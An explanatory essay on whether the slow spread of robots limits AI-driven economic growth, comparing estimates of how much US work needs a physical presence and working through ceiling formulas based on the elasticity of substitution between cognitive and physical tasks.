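# Whether physical automation sets the speed of AI-driven economic change

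## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence now does much of the work that people used to do at a computer but very little manual work. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what this gap means for the economy. Some expect the lack of machines that can build, repair and nurse to keep growth near its historical pace for decades. Others expect AI to lead to those machines soon after it masters office work, and expect physical output to then double about once a year. The answer matters for wages and for military power, which still depends on industrial capacity.

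The change has gone furthest in software. Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude writes more than 80 percent of the new production code in its codebase. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, though its engineers still approve what the models write (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing code themselves. In mathematics, AI systems prove conjectures that had been open for many years.

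Building sites, hospitals and kitchens have changed far less. People still lay pipes, stock shelves and lift patients. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted a record five million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The world has more than three billion workers, so there are fewer than two of these robots per thousand workers.

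### A ceiling, a delay and a growth rate

Robots could set the speed of economic change in three ways. They could set a ceiling, if output can rise only so far without them however good the AI becomes. They could cause a delay, lasting until they are good and numerous enough to matter. And they could set the growth rate, which is how fast output rises once they do the physical work. People often shift between these when they argue about the subject, and building a house is a simple example that shows the difference.

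Suppose AI gave every American house builder perfect design work for free. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) reports a National Association of Home Builders survey with usable answers from 41 builders. Their typical single-family house sold for $665,298 and cost $428,215 to construct, including $6,480, or 1.5 percent, for architecture and engineering. The sample is small, but design's share of construction cost has stayed between 1.2 and 1.6 percent in every round of the survey since 2013. Without paying for design, a builder could therefore build at most about 1.5 percent more houses on the same construction budget.

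Its exact height depends on what counts as design. If AI also did the work behind the builder's overhead, marketing and sales commissions for free, the saving would come to about 10 percent of the sale price, enough for roughly 12 percent more houses for the same money. Perfect plans might also save timber or hours on the site. But however good the plans are, somebody still has to dig and pour the foundation, which costs $43,002, and frame the house and its roof, which costs another $49,763.

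Suppose engineers are developing a robot crew that can do everything on the site. Until it works, builders have free plans and 1.5 percent more houses. Little changes on the day it works, because only one such crew exists. Suppose also that human crews in a region build 1,000 houses a year and the first robot crews build 10. The robot crews will match the human crews in a little under seven years if their number doubles every year, but in about 33 years if it doubles every five.

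This problem is smaller for software. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach millions of units, as Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out in *The Industrial Explosion*. The factories also take time to build. Manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average, according to Kording and Marinescu in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*.

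Once robots build the houses, the open question is how fast the number of houses will keep growing. The number of human crews can grow only slightly faster than the workforce. The number of robot crews can grow as fast as factories produce robots, and if robots also staff the factories, sawmills and mines, no step needs more human workers. The number of houses might then double every year or every ten years, depending on how long the machines take to copy themselves and everything they use. Land or another input may run short instead. Robots can't make more land, and Lynch's builders paid $91,057 for a finished lot.

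None of these numbers determines the others. A ceiling of 1.5 percent is compatible with a wait of three years or thirty, and with the number of houses doubling every year or barely increasing afterward. Binder explicitly separates the delay from the growth rate, and argues that slow adoption would postpone very fast growth but not prevent it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from Binder's longer study, covers a source of delay that would remain even if fully capable AI arrived tomorrow. The American economy produces many consumer goods and services but comparatively little machinery and raw metal, so it could not immediately grow at its fastest possible rate.

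### Tasks, bottlenecks and productivity

A cognitive task is work that someone could do remotely through a computer. A physical task requires a person or machine to be present, to move, handle or inspect things or to be with people. Kording and Marinescu (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They count surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical because somebody has to be in the room, however much thought the job takes. Many jobs include both kinds of task. An architect, for example, draws plans on a computer and visits the site to inspect the ground.

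A bottleneck is a task or input whose scarcity limits total output, however plentiful the others become. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, journalist Arjun Ramani and AI researcher Zhengdong Wang illustrate the idea with an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. They suggest that if AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. This follows if half the workforce initially writes, half builds, and people want the two products in a fixed ratio. After the speedup, writing needs only about one worker in a hundred, so nearly all the writers can become builders. Output of both products then roughly doubles, and even faster writing would add little because almost everyone is already building.

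The result in that example depends heavily on the fixed ratio. If people would accept more think-pieces in place of a building, faster writing would be worth far more. Economists measure this willingness to substitute with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is the percentage by which the use of one input rises relative to another when its relative price falls by one percent. Two inputs with σ = 0 are used in fixed proportions, like doors and door frames, while inputs with a very high σ are nearly interchangeable, like two brands of plywood, so builders buy whichever is cheaper.

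The dividing line is σ = 1. Below it, every input is essential, and no amount of one can make up for the absence of another. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a standard formula to combine the output of many tasks into one total. With just two tasks, cognitive output C and physical output P, the total is 1/(1/C + 1/P) when σ is 0.5. If C and P both equal 1, the total is 0.5. If C then grows without limit while P stays at 1, the total approaches 1, so unlimited cognitive output can only double the economy. When σ is 2, the same formula becomes (√C + √P)², which rises without limit as C does, even if P is zero.

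The cost share (s) of a set of tasks is the fraction of total spending that goes to them, such as the 1.5 percent of construction cost that goes to design. It gives a good first estimate of how much a small saving on those tasks lowers the total cost. If design becomes 10 percent cheaper, the cost of construction falls by 0.15 percent. The estimate is less reliable for large changes, because cost shares change too. When σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper accounts for a smaller share of spending even though people use more of it. Jones and Tonetti give computers as an example. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers as a return on capital fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

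Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. A builder raises it by getting more houses out of the same crews, tools and timber, but not by doubling all three to build twice as many houses. In American private business, TFP grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. Robots could multiply output without raising TFP, simply by adding to the inputs. Binder's calculation of very fast growth assumes that after machines replace human labour, the number of machines grows but technology does not improve.

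The last term is complementary invention, meaning a later invention without which an earlier one yields only part of its value. Free, perfect plans would be worth much more than 1.5 percent if machines on the site could cheaply build things that are too slow or fiddly for human crews. A capable construction robot would be a complementary invention to the AI that drew the plans. It would be hard to divide the gain between the two, since neither could have produced it alone.

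### The main positions

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, argue that automation speeds up the economy only gradually. Human labour, which improves slowly, still does some of the tasks on which everything else depends, and the scarcity of those tasks slows growth.

Neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that the returns to intelligence level off when physical inputs do not grow with it. "We kind of need actual stuff," Kording told Penn Today.

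Ramani and Wang (2023) argue that AI able to push growth far beyond its historical rate is very hard to achieve for technical, social and economic reasons, though they do not rule it out.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks AGI would lead to capable robots, and that a fully automated economy could then double its physical output roughly every year. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all remote work at a competitive cost.

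Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, think machines will take over physical tasks later than cognitive ones. They think robots building more robots could then double their numbers in about a year at first, and much faster later. They call this an industrial explosion and describe their estimates as rough.

These views differ largely because they start from different assumptions. Kording and Marinescu mainly ask how far more AI can raise output while physical capacity hardly grows. Binder assumes AGI already exists and asks how fast machines could multiply after that. Economists are closer to Binder on the effects of full automation than their forecasts suggest. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Even in Jones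 and Tonetti's work, one of the two simulations ends in explosive growth around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks holding output back.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first part of Binder's longer study, goes further and treats the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation will not happen, which makes it "a claim about technology rather than economics". But a slow-growth forecast doesn't have to imply this, because an economist can expect full automation only after a long delay and still forecast modest growth for the next twenty years.

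## How much work needs a body

How far AI can change the economy without robots depends first on how much of today's work needs a person or machine on site. Estimates of this share for the United States range from about 30 percent to nearly 70 percent. Researchers mostly agree about what electricians do, but they disagree about whether teaching in a classroom is physical work and whether to count jobs, hours, wages or tasks.

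### Jobs that people can do from home

The best-known estimate dates from the first months of the pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes almost 1,000 occupations, based partly on surveys of workers. They chose 15 conditions that would rule out working from home, such as wearing protective equipment or walking for most of the day, and excluded any occupation that met at least one. The remaining occupations accounted for 37 percent of American jobs and 46 percent of wages. The physical share was therefore 63 percent of jobs but only 54 percent of wages, because jobs that people can do from home usually pay more.

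The result is sensitive to the conditions used. One condition excludes occupations in which performing for or working directly with the public is very important. About 8.6 percent of jobs fail only that condition, and without it the share of jobs that can be done from home would rise to about 46 percent. The treatment of teachers also matters. Dingel and Neiman class 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, as many were doing that spring. They calculate that classing teachers as unable to do so would cut the home-working share by about six percentage points, to 31 percent. As a check, they also scored occupations by hand, and both judged that childcare workers could not work from home, although the O*NET conditions had put those workers in the home-working group.

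The physical share is higher in poorer countries. Fewer than a quarter of jobs in Mexico and Turkey pass the same test, compared with more than 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. The other estimates below are all for the United States, so they probably understate the physical share worldwide.

A second method is to look at what people did when they had to stay at home. Kording and Marinescu write that 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic, and take this as a sign that a large share of tasks needs no body. Their source is *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021), which uses surveys of Americans taken every month or so from May 2020. That May, 40 percent of respondents worked from home, 26 percent worked on business premises, and just over a third did not work at all. The 60 percent is roughly 40 out of 66. It is a share of days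 worked, so it excludes people who weren't working, such as a cook whose restaurant had closed. The survey also left out anyone who had earned less than $20,000 in 2019, and low earners rarely work from home. By March 2021 the share of workdays done from home had fallen to about 45 percent.

The numbers are much lower in ordinary years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* found that telework was available to 14.7 percent of workers in 2025. But that share depends on what employers allow as well as what the work requires, and many people commute to an office to work at a computer. Job advertisements have the same weakness. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly 600 million of them by whether a new employee could work remotely at least one day a week. An accountant whose firm wants everyone in the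 office would count as non-remote, although AI could do most of the job without a body.

### Hours and tasks

Most jobs mix physical and nonphysical work, so some researchers divide jobs into tasks. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate in the McKinsey Global Institute report *Agents, robots, and us* that 35 percent of American work hours require physical capabilities. About 40 percent of workers, including drivers, cooks and healthcare aides, spend more than half their working time on physical tasks.

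Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* goes task by task instead. Its author had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task in O*NET by whether someone could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. It labeled 34 percent of tasks as remote, leaving 66 percent as physical. In 13 percent of occupations, all five of the most important tasks could be done remotely, compared with the 37 percent of jobs that Dingel and Neiman  classified as remote using the same database. The author suggests that much of the gap arises because the 2020 study asked what people could manage during an emergency, when a doctor's appointment by video was good enough. The 66 percent figure is fairly rough because the author checked only a small sample of the labels by hand.

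Physical work is therefore about a third of the total by one of these methods and two thirds by the other. Part of the gap may come from measuring hours in one case and tasks in the other, since some tasks fill the day and others take minutes, but the bigger difference is probably in what each method counts as physical. Yee and colleagues count work as physical if it needs physical capabilities. A teacher who notices from a pupil's expression that the lesson isn't getting through is using social and emotional capabilities, so that time is nonphysical. GPT-4o classified tasks by whether somebody could do them from home, and a task can require being on site without requiring physical labor.

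Estimates of the share of American workers who do physical work can range from about 30 to 70 percent, even when they come from the same government survey. In 2025, 30.3 percent of workers had sedentary jobs, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) defines as jobs in which people lift no more than 10 pounds and sit for at least two thirds of the day. If everyone else does physical work, the share is about 70 percent. Kording and Marinescu's simulations instead use 29.6 percent, a figure from the 2023 round of the survey that they describe as the share of workers who need to use their feet or legs. That description must mean something narrower than standing, because the average worker stands for 55.1 percent of the workday, which would be impossible if only 30 percent of workers ever stood. Kording and Marinescu note that a different question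 in the survey gives a similar result, with 34 percent of workers not using a keyboard, but people who use a keyboard may also do physical work, as a surgeon might.

### Cognitive work that people do in person

Surgery and classroom teaching cause most of the difficulty in separating physical from cognitive work. Kording and Marinescu's definition counts both as physical, but in one check on their 29.6 percent figure they sort workers by broad occupational group, which puts surgeons, nurses and teachers on the cognitive side. By this method, manual occupations account for 30 percent of all American earnings and 44 percent of employment.

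Their table is detailed enough to recalculate the physical share with healthcare practitioners, who receive 9.5 percent of earnings, and education workers, who receive 5.8 percent, included. Counting both groups as physical raises the share from 30 to 46 percent of earnings, and from 44 to 56 percent of employment. This overcounts some of their work, since radiologists can read scans from anywhere and teachers plan lessons at home. It also still counts shop assistants as cognitive workers, although most of them have to be in the shop.

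The McKinsey estimate changes just as much. In Yee and colleagues' figures, roughly a third of nonphysical hours, or about 22 percent of all hours, draw on social and emotional skills. If all of those hours needed someone present, the physical share would be 57 percent instead of 35. That is also too high, because people often negotiate and coach by video.

How much of this work needs a body depends partly on what people will tolerate. A surgeon can't remove an appendix remotely without a robot to operate on the patient. A teacher can explain fractions through a screen, but can't easily keep a class of seven-year-olds in their seats that way. American school districts that taught remotely during the pandemic had significantly worse test results, according to research that Kording and Marinescu cite. Pupils still learned something, so it seems wrong to call teaching either fully remote or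 fully physical.

Records of who uses AI give more direct evidence. Kording and Marinescu cite two 2025 studies of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Both found that the tools were less used and less applicable in occupations such as transportation, food preparation and healthcare support. This pattern fits the division between cognitive and physical work, but the studies so far don't measure how much work is physical, because people may not use AI for other reasons, including habit, cost and their employer's rules.

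### The jobs that self-reproducing industry needs

Teachers and nurses matter much less if the question is how fast machines could build more machines. Binder's 2026 breakdown covers only the jobs needed in an economy that produces nothing but more of itself. It starts from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaces human workers with robots and computer chips. The resulting economy consists largely of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear, including the work of waiters, babysitters and lawyers.

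Binder then splits the remaining occupations into O*NET activities and weights each activity by the number of people who perform it. More than half of the tasks are either unnecessary or could be done by a remote worker. The remote tasks are mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Another 6 percent involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, where the person provides vision and control. About 8 percent are perceptual, such as reading an instrument or measuring a part. The remaining 33 percent require movement and manual dexterity.

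Binder emphasises that only a third of the tasks need hands. The physical share is larger, because driving a crane and measuring a part also need on-site equipment, even if only a camera and a control link. Together the three groups make up 47 percent of tasks. Leaving the unnecessary tasks out of the total would raise this share further, to 52 percent if they were a tenth of all tasks.

Factory jobs account for half of the manual work, outdoor field work for 32 percent, and maintenance and repair for 18 percent. Binder expects them to get harder to automate in that order. A factory owner can design the building so that every part arrives in the same place, facing the same way. On a building site, the ground is uneven, the weather changes, and the machine has to move to the work. Repair is harder still because breakdowns are all different, and the broken part may sit behind other equipment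 in a space barely big enough for an arm.

Manual work in factories makes up about 16 percent of all labour in these industries, manual work in the field about 11 percent, and manual maintenance work about 6 percent. The categories are approximate, since factory workers also repair machines and much maintenance is routine servicing. Maintenance is a small share, but a factory will eventually stop if nobody can fix its machines. These shares don't measure whether robots can do the work.

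### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The table applies each method to three occupations. The shares come from the sources, while some of the classifications follow from applying their rules.

| Estimate | Physical share | Nurse | Electrician | Schoolteacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | 63% of jobs, 54% of wages | Physical | Physical | Cognitive |
| Barrero and colleagues | About 40% of days worked in May 2020 | Physical if working on site | Physical if working on site, left out if not working | Cognitive if teaching from home |
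| Kording and Marinescu, manual occupations | 30% of earnings, 44% of employment | Cognitive | Physical | Cognitive |
| Yee and colleagues | 35% of hours | About half physical | Mostly physical | Mostly cognitive |
| Epoch AI | 66% of tasks | Split task by task | Split task by task | Split task by task |
| Binder | 47% of tasks in heavy industry | Not needed | Needed, largely manual | Not needed |

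The nurse's classification varies the most between methods. Dingel and Neiman's conditions include exposure to disease at least once a week, which makes all of a nurse's work physical, including updating records. Kording and Marinescu's earnings table classifies nurses as cognitive workers, so even lifting a patient counts as cognitive work. Nearly every method classifies the electrician as physical, but those that split jobs into parts would still count preparing quotes and invoices as cognitive.

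Wages are a better weight than jobs, hours or tasks for estimating how far AI could raise output, because they come closer to a cost share. An hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than an hour of a cook's, and because physical jobs pay less on average, counting jobs overstates the physical share. Binder's 47 percent is useful for the later question of how fast automated industry could grow, but it describes an economy without most of today's services, so it isn't an estimate of the physical share of the current economy.

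A reasonable central estimate is that physical work earns 50 percent of wages. This lies between 46 percent, from a corrected version of Kording and Marinescu's table, and 54 percent, from Dingel and Neiman, who count nurses as physical but teachers as cognitive. The low estimate is 30 percent, which includes only manual occupations. Using that figure means assuming that AI without a body could take over nearly everything doctors, nurses and teachers do.

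At the high end, work that needs a body receives about 60 percent of American wages. Dingel and Neiman's wage figure is close to that if teachers count as physical workers. Yee and colleagues' figures also give about 60 percent if social work is included, because work that is neither physical nor social receives only about 40 percent of wages. Epoch AI's figure of 66 percent is higher, but it is a share of tasks and would probably fall if tasks were weighted by pay.

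Cognitive work accounts for the rest of wages, between 40 and 70 percent, again with a middle estimate of 50. Its share of total spending is smaller, because total spending also covers land, buildings and machines.

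## How far output can rise if only cognitive work is automated

Cognitive work earns about half of American wages, but the economy wouldn't necessarily double if AI did all of it for free. The gain depends on how far extra cognitive work can make up for the lack of extra physical work. Jones and Tonetti calculate an upper limit by assuming that AI does every cognitive task with infinite productivity while physical output stays unchanged.

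### The ceiling formula

The calculation extends the earlier two-task example with σ = 0.5, in which total output Y is 1/(1/C + 1/P). That is the same as writing 1/Y = 1/C + 1/P. Other values of σ require a power, r, and the general formula also has weights a and b for the importance of cognitive and physical tasks:

1/Y^r = a/C^r + b/P^r, where r = (1 − σ)/σ

The power r is 1 when σ is 0.5, and it rises as σ falls. In a competitive economy, the two terms on the right are in the same proportion as spending on the two kinds of task. So if cognitive tasks have a cost share s, a/C^r is a fraction s of the total and b/P^r is the remaining 1 − s.

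Now suppose AI makes C infinite. The cognitive term shrinks to zero, while the physical term stays the same because P hasn't changed. The total, 1/Y^r, therefore falls to 1 − s times its old value. Solving for Y shows that output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use s = 1/3 for cognitive work. About two thirds of American national income goes to labour, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive tasks, which matches the central estimate of 50 percent of wages. The fraction 1/(1 − s) is then 1.5. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises by 50 percent. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, the exponent is 3/7 and output rises by 19 percent (the paper gives 18). The gain is 14 percent at σ = 0.25, while at σ = 0.75 output reaches 3.4 times its original level.

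A 19 percent gain is small, given that it assumes unlimited free work by every kind of lawyer, programmer and accountant. The American economy has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and at that rate it grows 19 percent in about nine years. Most of the gain wouldn't require AI to be anywhere near infinitely productive, since at σ = 0.3, doubling cognitive output would raise total output by 14 percent.

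The gain can be smaller than the cost share because an economy as a whole can't hire extra physical workers from elsewhere. A single builder who gets free design work can spend the savings on more carpenters and build more houses in proportion to the money saved, but those carpenters come from other employers. The formula holds the amount of physical work fixed, so it leaves out whatever displaced office workers could add by taking physical jobs.

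The next table shows the maximum factor by which output can rise for the range of cognitive wage shares estimated earlier, assuming that labour receives two thirds of income.

| σ | Cognitive work earns 40% of wages | 50% of wages | 70% of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 1.84 | 2.57 |
| 0.75 | 2.54 | 3.38 | 6.59 |
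| 0.9 | 16 | 38 | 286 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 changes the ceiling far more than the choice of wage share does, in every column. With σ at 0.3, assuming that AI could do nearly everything doctors and teachers do raises the ceiling from 19 percent to 31. Labour's share of income matters least. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American private business, it had fallen to 58 percent by 2023, and using that number would lower the central figure from 19 percent to about 16.

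If AI became infinitely productive at a set of tasks with a small cost share s, output would rise by roughly s × σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did all the work of the software industry with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 0.7 percent at σ = 0.25, 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and 6 percent at σ = 0.75. These gains include only the value of having today's kinds of software for free, not the value of anything that better software might help people invent.

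The same formula shows how much a few tasks could limit output even if robots did nearly everything else. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks, cognitive and physical, and people always do the other 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. If the tasks people do account for 5 percent of spending at the start, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 20 at σ = 0.5 but only about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks or more people do them, and nearly all spending goes to those tasks.

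### Why there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more

As σ approaches 1, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows without limit, and so does the ceiling on output. At σ = 1, the production formula becomes Y = C^s × P^(1 − s). If s is 1/3, a thousandfold increase in cognitive output raises total output tenfold, and a millionfold increase raises it a hundredfold. Output is still zero without physical work, but a fixed amount of physical work no longer limits how far output can rise.

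When σ is above 1, r is negative, so the cognitive term grows with C and output is possible without physical work. At σ = 2, the same thousandfold increase in cognitive output would multiply total output by about 126.

This is hard to believe for the whole economy, since people need physical goods such as food. A σ above 1 is more plausible over a limited range, in which people replace some trips with video calls and some shops with websites. Epoch AI's article on remote work uses values of σ from 0.5 to 10. Its author considers the high end more likely, and calculates that output would grow more than tenfold if AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000. At σ = 0.5 output would still double, but only because half of the displaced remote workers move into physical jobs. Without that move, the ceiling formula limits output to about 1.5 times its original level.

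### Why more AI adds less and less

Kording and Marinescu's model also puts a ceiling on output, but it lets workers change jobs and tracks their wages. Its economy has a physical sector, where people work with physical equipment, and an intelligence sector, where people and AI do cognitive tasks. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two sectors' outputs is 0.6. Within the intelligence sector it is 2.2, so tasks there can replace one another fairly easily.

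Kording and Marinescu explain the ceiling with the idea of an effector, which is anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful. A better controller can get more cars out of a production line and scrap fewer parts. But once the line runs at its mechanical limit, an even better controller adds nothing, which they call intelligence saturation.

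At σ = 0.6, total output approaches its limit gradually. If a third of spending goes to cognitive tasks and physical output stays fixed, the first doubling of cognitive output raises total output by 22 percent, while the fourth raises it by less than 7 percent. Kording and Marinescu also include smaller diminishing returns within the intelligence sector, where doubling both the AI and the people raises the sector's output by only about 92 percent, based on an estimate for professional services.

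As AI takes over more cognitive tasks, the people in the intelligence sector crowd into the tasks that are left, and an extra worker there adds less to output. Some of them switch to physical work, where they can earn more, until wages in the two sectors are equal again. Once AI does every cognitive task, everyone works in the physical sector.

Cheap, plentiful cognitive work pushes wages up by making each physical worker more productive, as good plans and scheduling do for a building crew. But workers who move into physical jobs share a fixed stock of machines and buildings with the people already there, so each extra worker adds less, which pushes wages down. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise while AI is taking over the first cognitive tasks and fall when it takes over the last ones.

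This rise and fall in wages is not a firm prediction, because it depends on the model's assumptions. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights for illustration, including a weight of 0.20 on the physical sector. When they raise that weight to 0.35, wages rise throughout. The main simulation also keeps the amount of AI fixed while AI takes over more tasks. If AI instead doubles every six months and takes over all cognitive tasks within five years, wages rise quickly and then level off.

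A higher σ allows more output but can lower wages. If people readily accept an online course in place of a classroom, AI can expand the economy further, but teachers who move into in-person work face competition from the online course. In Kording and Marinescu's model, wages end up higher after full automation of cognitive work than they were before it when σ is 0.5, but much lower when σ is 0.9. Doubling the stock of physical capital raises the peak in wages, because the people who switch to physical work have more equipment to use.

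In this model, wages can fall only if the share of people doing physical work rises, which is easy to check. Kording and Marinescu read a 2025 labour market study by Hampole and colleagues as showing little change in that share, or even a decline. The share may still rise later, since the study covers an early period when AI could do much less.

### Which physical tasks hold growth back

Jones and Tonetti give all tasks a σ below 1, which makes every task essential, so a shortage of waiters limits the economy in the same way as a shortage of electricians. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates such work into two categories, bottleneck and supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its marginal value rises without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its marginal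 value stays bounded.

Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks include producing food and energy, providing shelter, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science, while supplementary work includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design and customer support. Both lists mix physical and cognitive tasks. If the lists are right, a lack of robot waiters would hardly matter for growth, but a lack of robots that can repair power lines could matter a great deal. Restrepo suggests that "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

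Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work, after which output grows as fast as computing power. This conclusion assumes that computers can do any physical task at some finite cost by controlling suitable machines. It therefore applies to an economy that already has capable robots, and doesn't show how far AI could raise output without them.

Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, like walking and gripping, are often hard for machines, while tasks people find hard, like mathematics, can be easy for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops Restrepo's assumption that computers can do every essential task at some cost, and supposes instead that they can't do some of the physical ones at any cost. Human labour then keeps a fixed share of income, whereas in Restrepo's model its share falls toward zero.

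Output still grows without limit, because Bara's main result assumes σ = 1. If half of spending goes to physical tasks, people do a fixed amount of them, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year, as in Bara's numerical example, output grows by about 10 percent a year forever. With σ below 1 and the same permanent human tasks, output would instead approach a ceiling, and nearly all income would go to physical work.

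In Bara's example, machines also take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92, at a very high but finite cost. These dates are not useful as forecasts because the example has a workforce of only about half a million people and uses, as the world's yearly computing capacity, a number that the paper elsewhere gives in FLOPS (calculations per second).

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that machines may not need to do every task for output to grow without limit, only a sufficient set of them. That makes unlimited growth easier to reach, but they also warn that inputs that aren't tasks, such as space, energy and materials like rare-earth metals, could run short even if machines did all the work.

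### How good the evidence for a low σ is

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti's paper, attributes the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. The evidence on how much bottlenecks limit output is thinner than the precise formulas suggest. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that no one has directly measured σ between physical and cognitive work. Like Jones and Tonetti, they rely mainly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines and buildings.

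*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates of that elasticity from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. Correcting for problems with the methods, and for journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others, lowered the average to 0.3. With s = 1/3, output can rise at most 38-fold if σ = 0.9, but only 19 percent if σ = 0.3.

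Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates for capital and labour of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young, but argue that even these are too high for σ between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can shift spending between tasks and can also buy machines to do tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, whereas σ describes only the shift between tasks. This is a good argument for a low σ across tasks in general, and supports Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3.

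It's less clear that the estimates apply to physical and cognitive work. Kording and Marinescu reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like a cognitive one. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes production similarly, with machines performing physical actions and people or AI instructing them. But a welder is labour that does physical work, and a server is capital that does cognitive work. Even if a study correctly found that welders and welding machines are hard to interchange, we couldn't infer from it how easily welders and accountants can be interchanged.

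Epoch AI's article uses more closely related evidence and arrives at much higher estimates. One source is a review of 682 estimates of how easily firms substitute between skilled and unskilled workers. Most of them lie between 1 and 3, and the review suggests a true value near 4 after correcting for publication bias. But skilled workers can also do physical work, which makes them good substitutes for other workers. A graduate can stock shelves if a shop is short of staff, but an AI system without a robot can't.

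Epoch AI also draws on evidence from the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that remote work can replace much in-person work. However, most of the people who went home probably kept doing the same cognitive tasks, so their switch doesn't show that remote work can replace physical work such as bricklaying. Government support also propped up spending at the time.

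The author accepts that the pandemic may only have revealed how much work was already remote, but argues that automation would have a very large effect in that case too. Under the ceiling formula, this doesn't hold when σ is low. Even if cognitive work earns 70 percent of wages, output rises by only 31 percent at σ = 0.3. Epoch AI's lower value for σ, 0.5, isn't a firm minimum, because it comes from how people choose between food and other goods.

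The history of computers provides little evidence about σ. People today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that they aren't 100 million times as productive. But computers receive 3 to 4 percent of business income, so even at σ = 1 a 100-million-fold increase in computing would only roughly double output.

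The fall in computers' share of income since 2000 is more informative, and Jones and Tonetti take it as a sign that σ is below 1. But the fall is small compared with the drop in computer prices. Kording and Marinescu write that the price of computing roughly halves every two years. At that rate, with σ = 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share of income would have fallen from 4.3 percent to almost nothing in 25 years. It fell only to 3.0 percent, probably because firms kept finding new uses for computers.

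This suggests that the economy adapts much better over decades than a σ of 0.3 implies. Firms can redesign a product so that it needs less physical work, as banks did when they moved services from branches to websites. Kording and Marinescu accept that such changes could raise σ, and that growth from AI would have no limit if σ rose above 1. But many of the new uses for computers were cognitive tasks that people had done before. Once AI does every cognitive task, further gains would have to come from eliminating physical tasks or building machines to do them.

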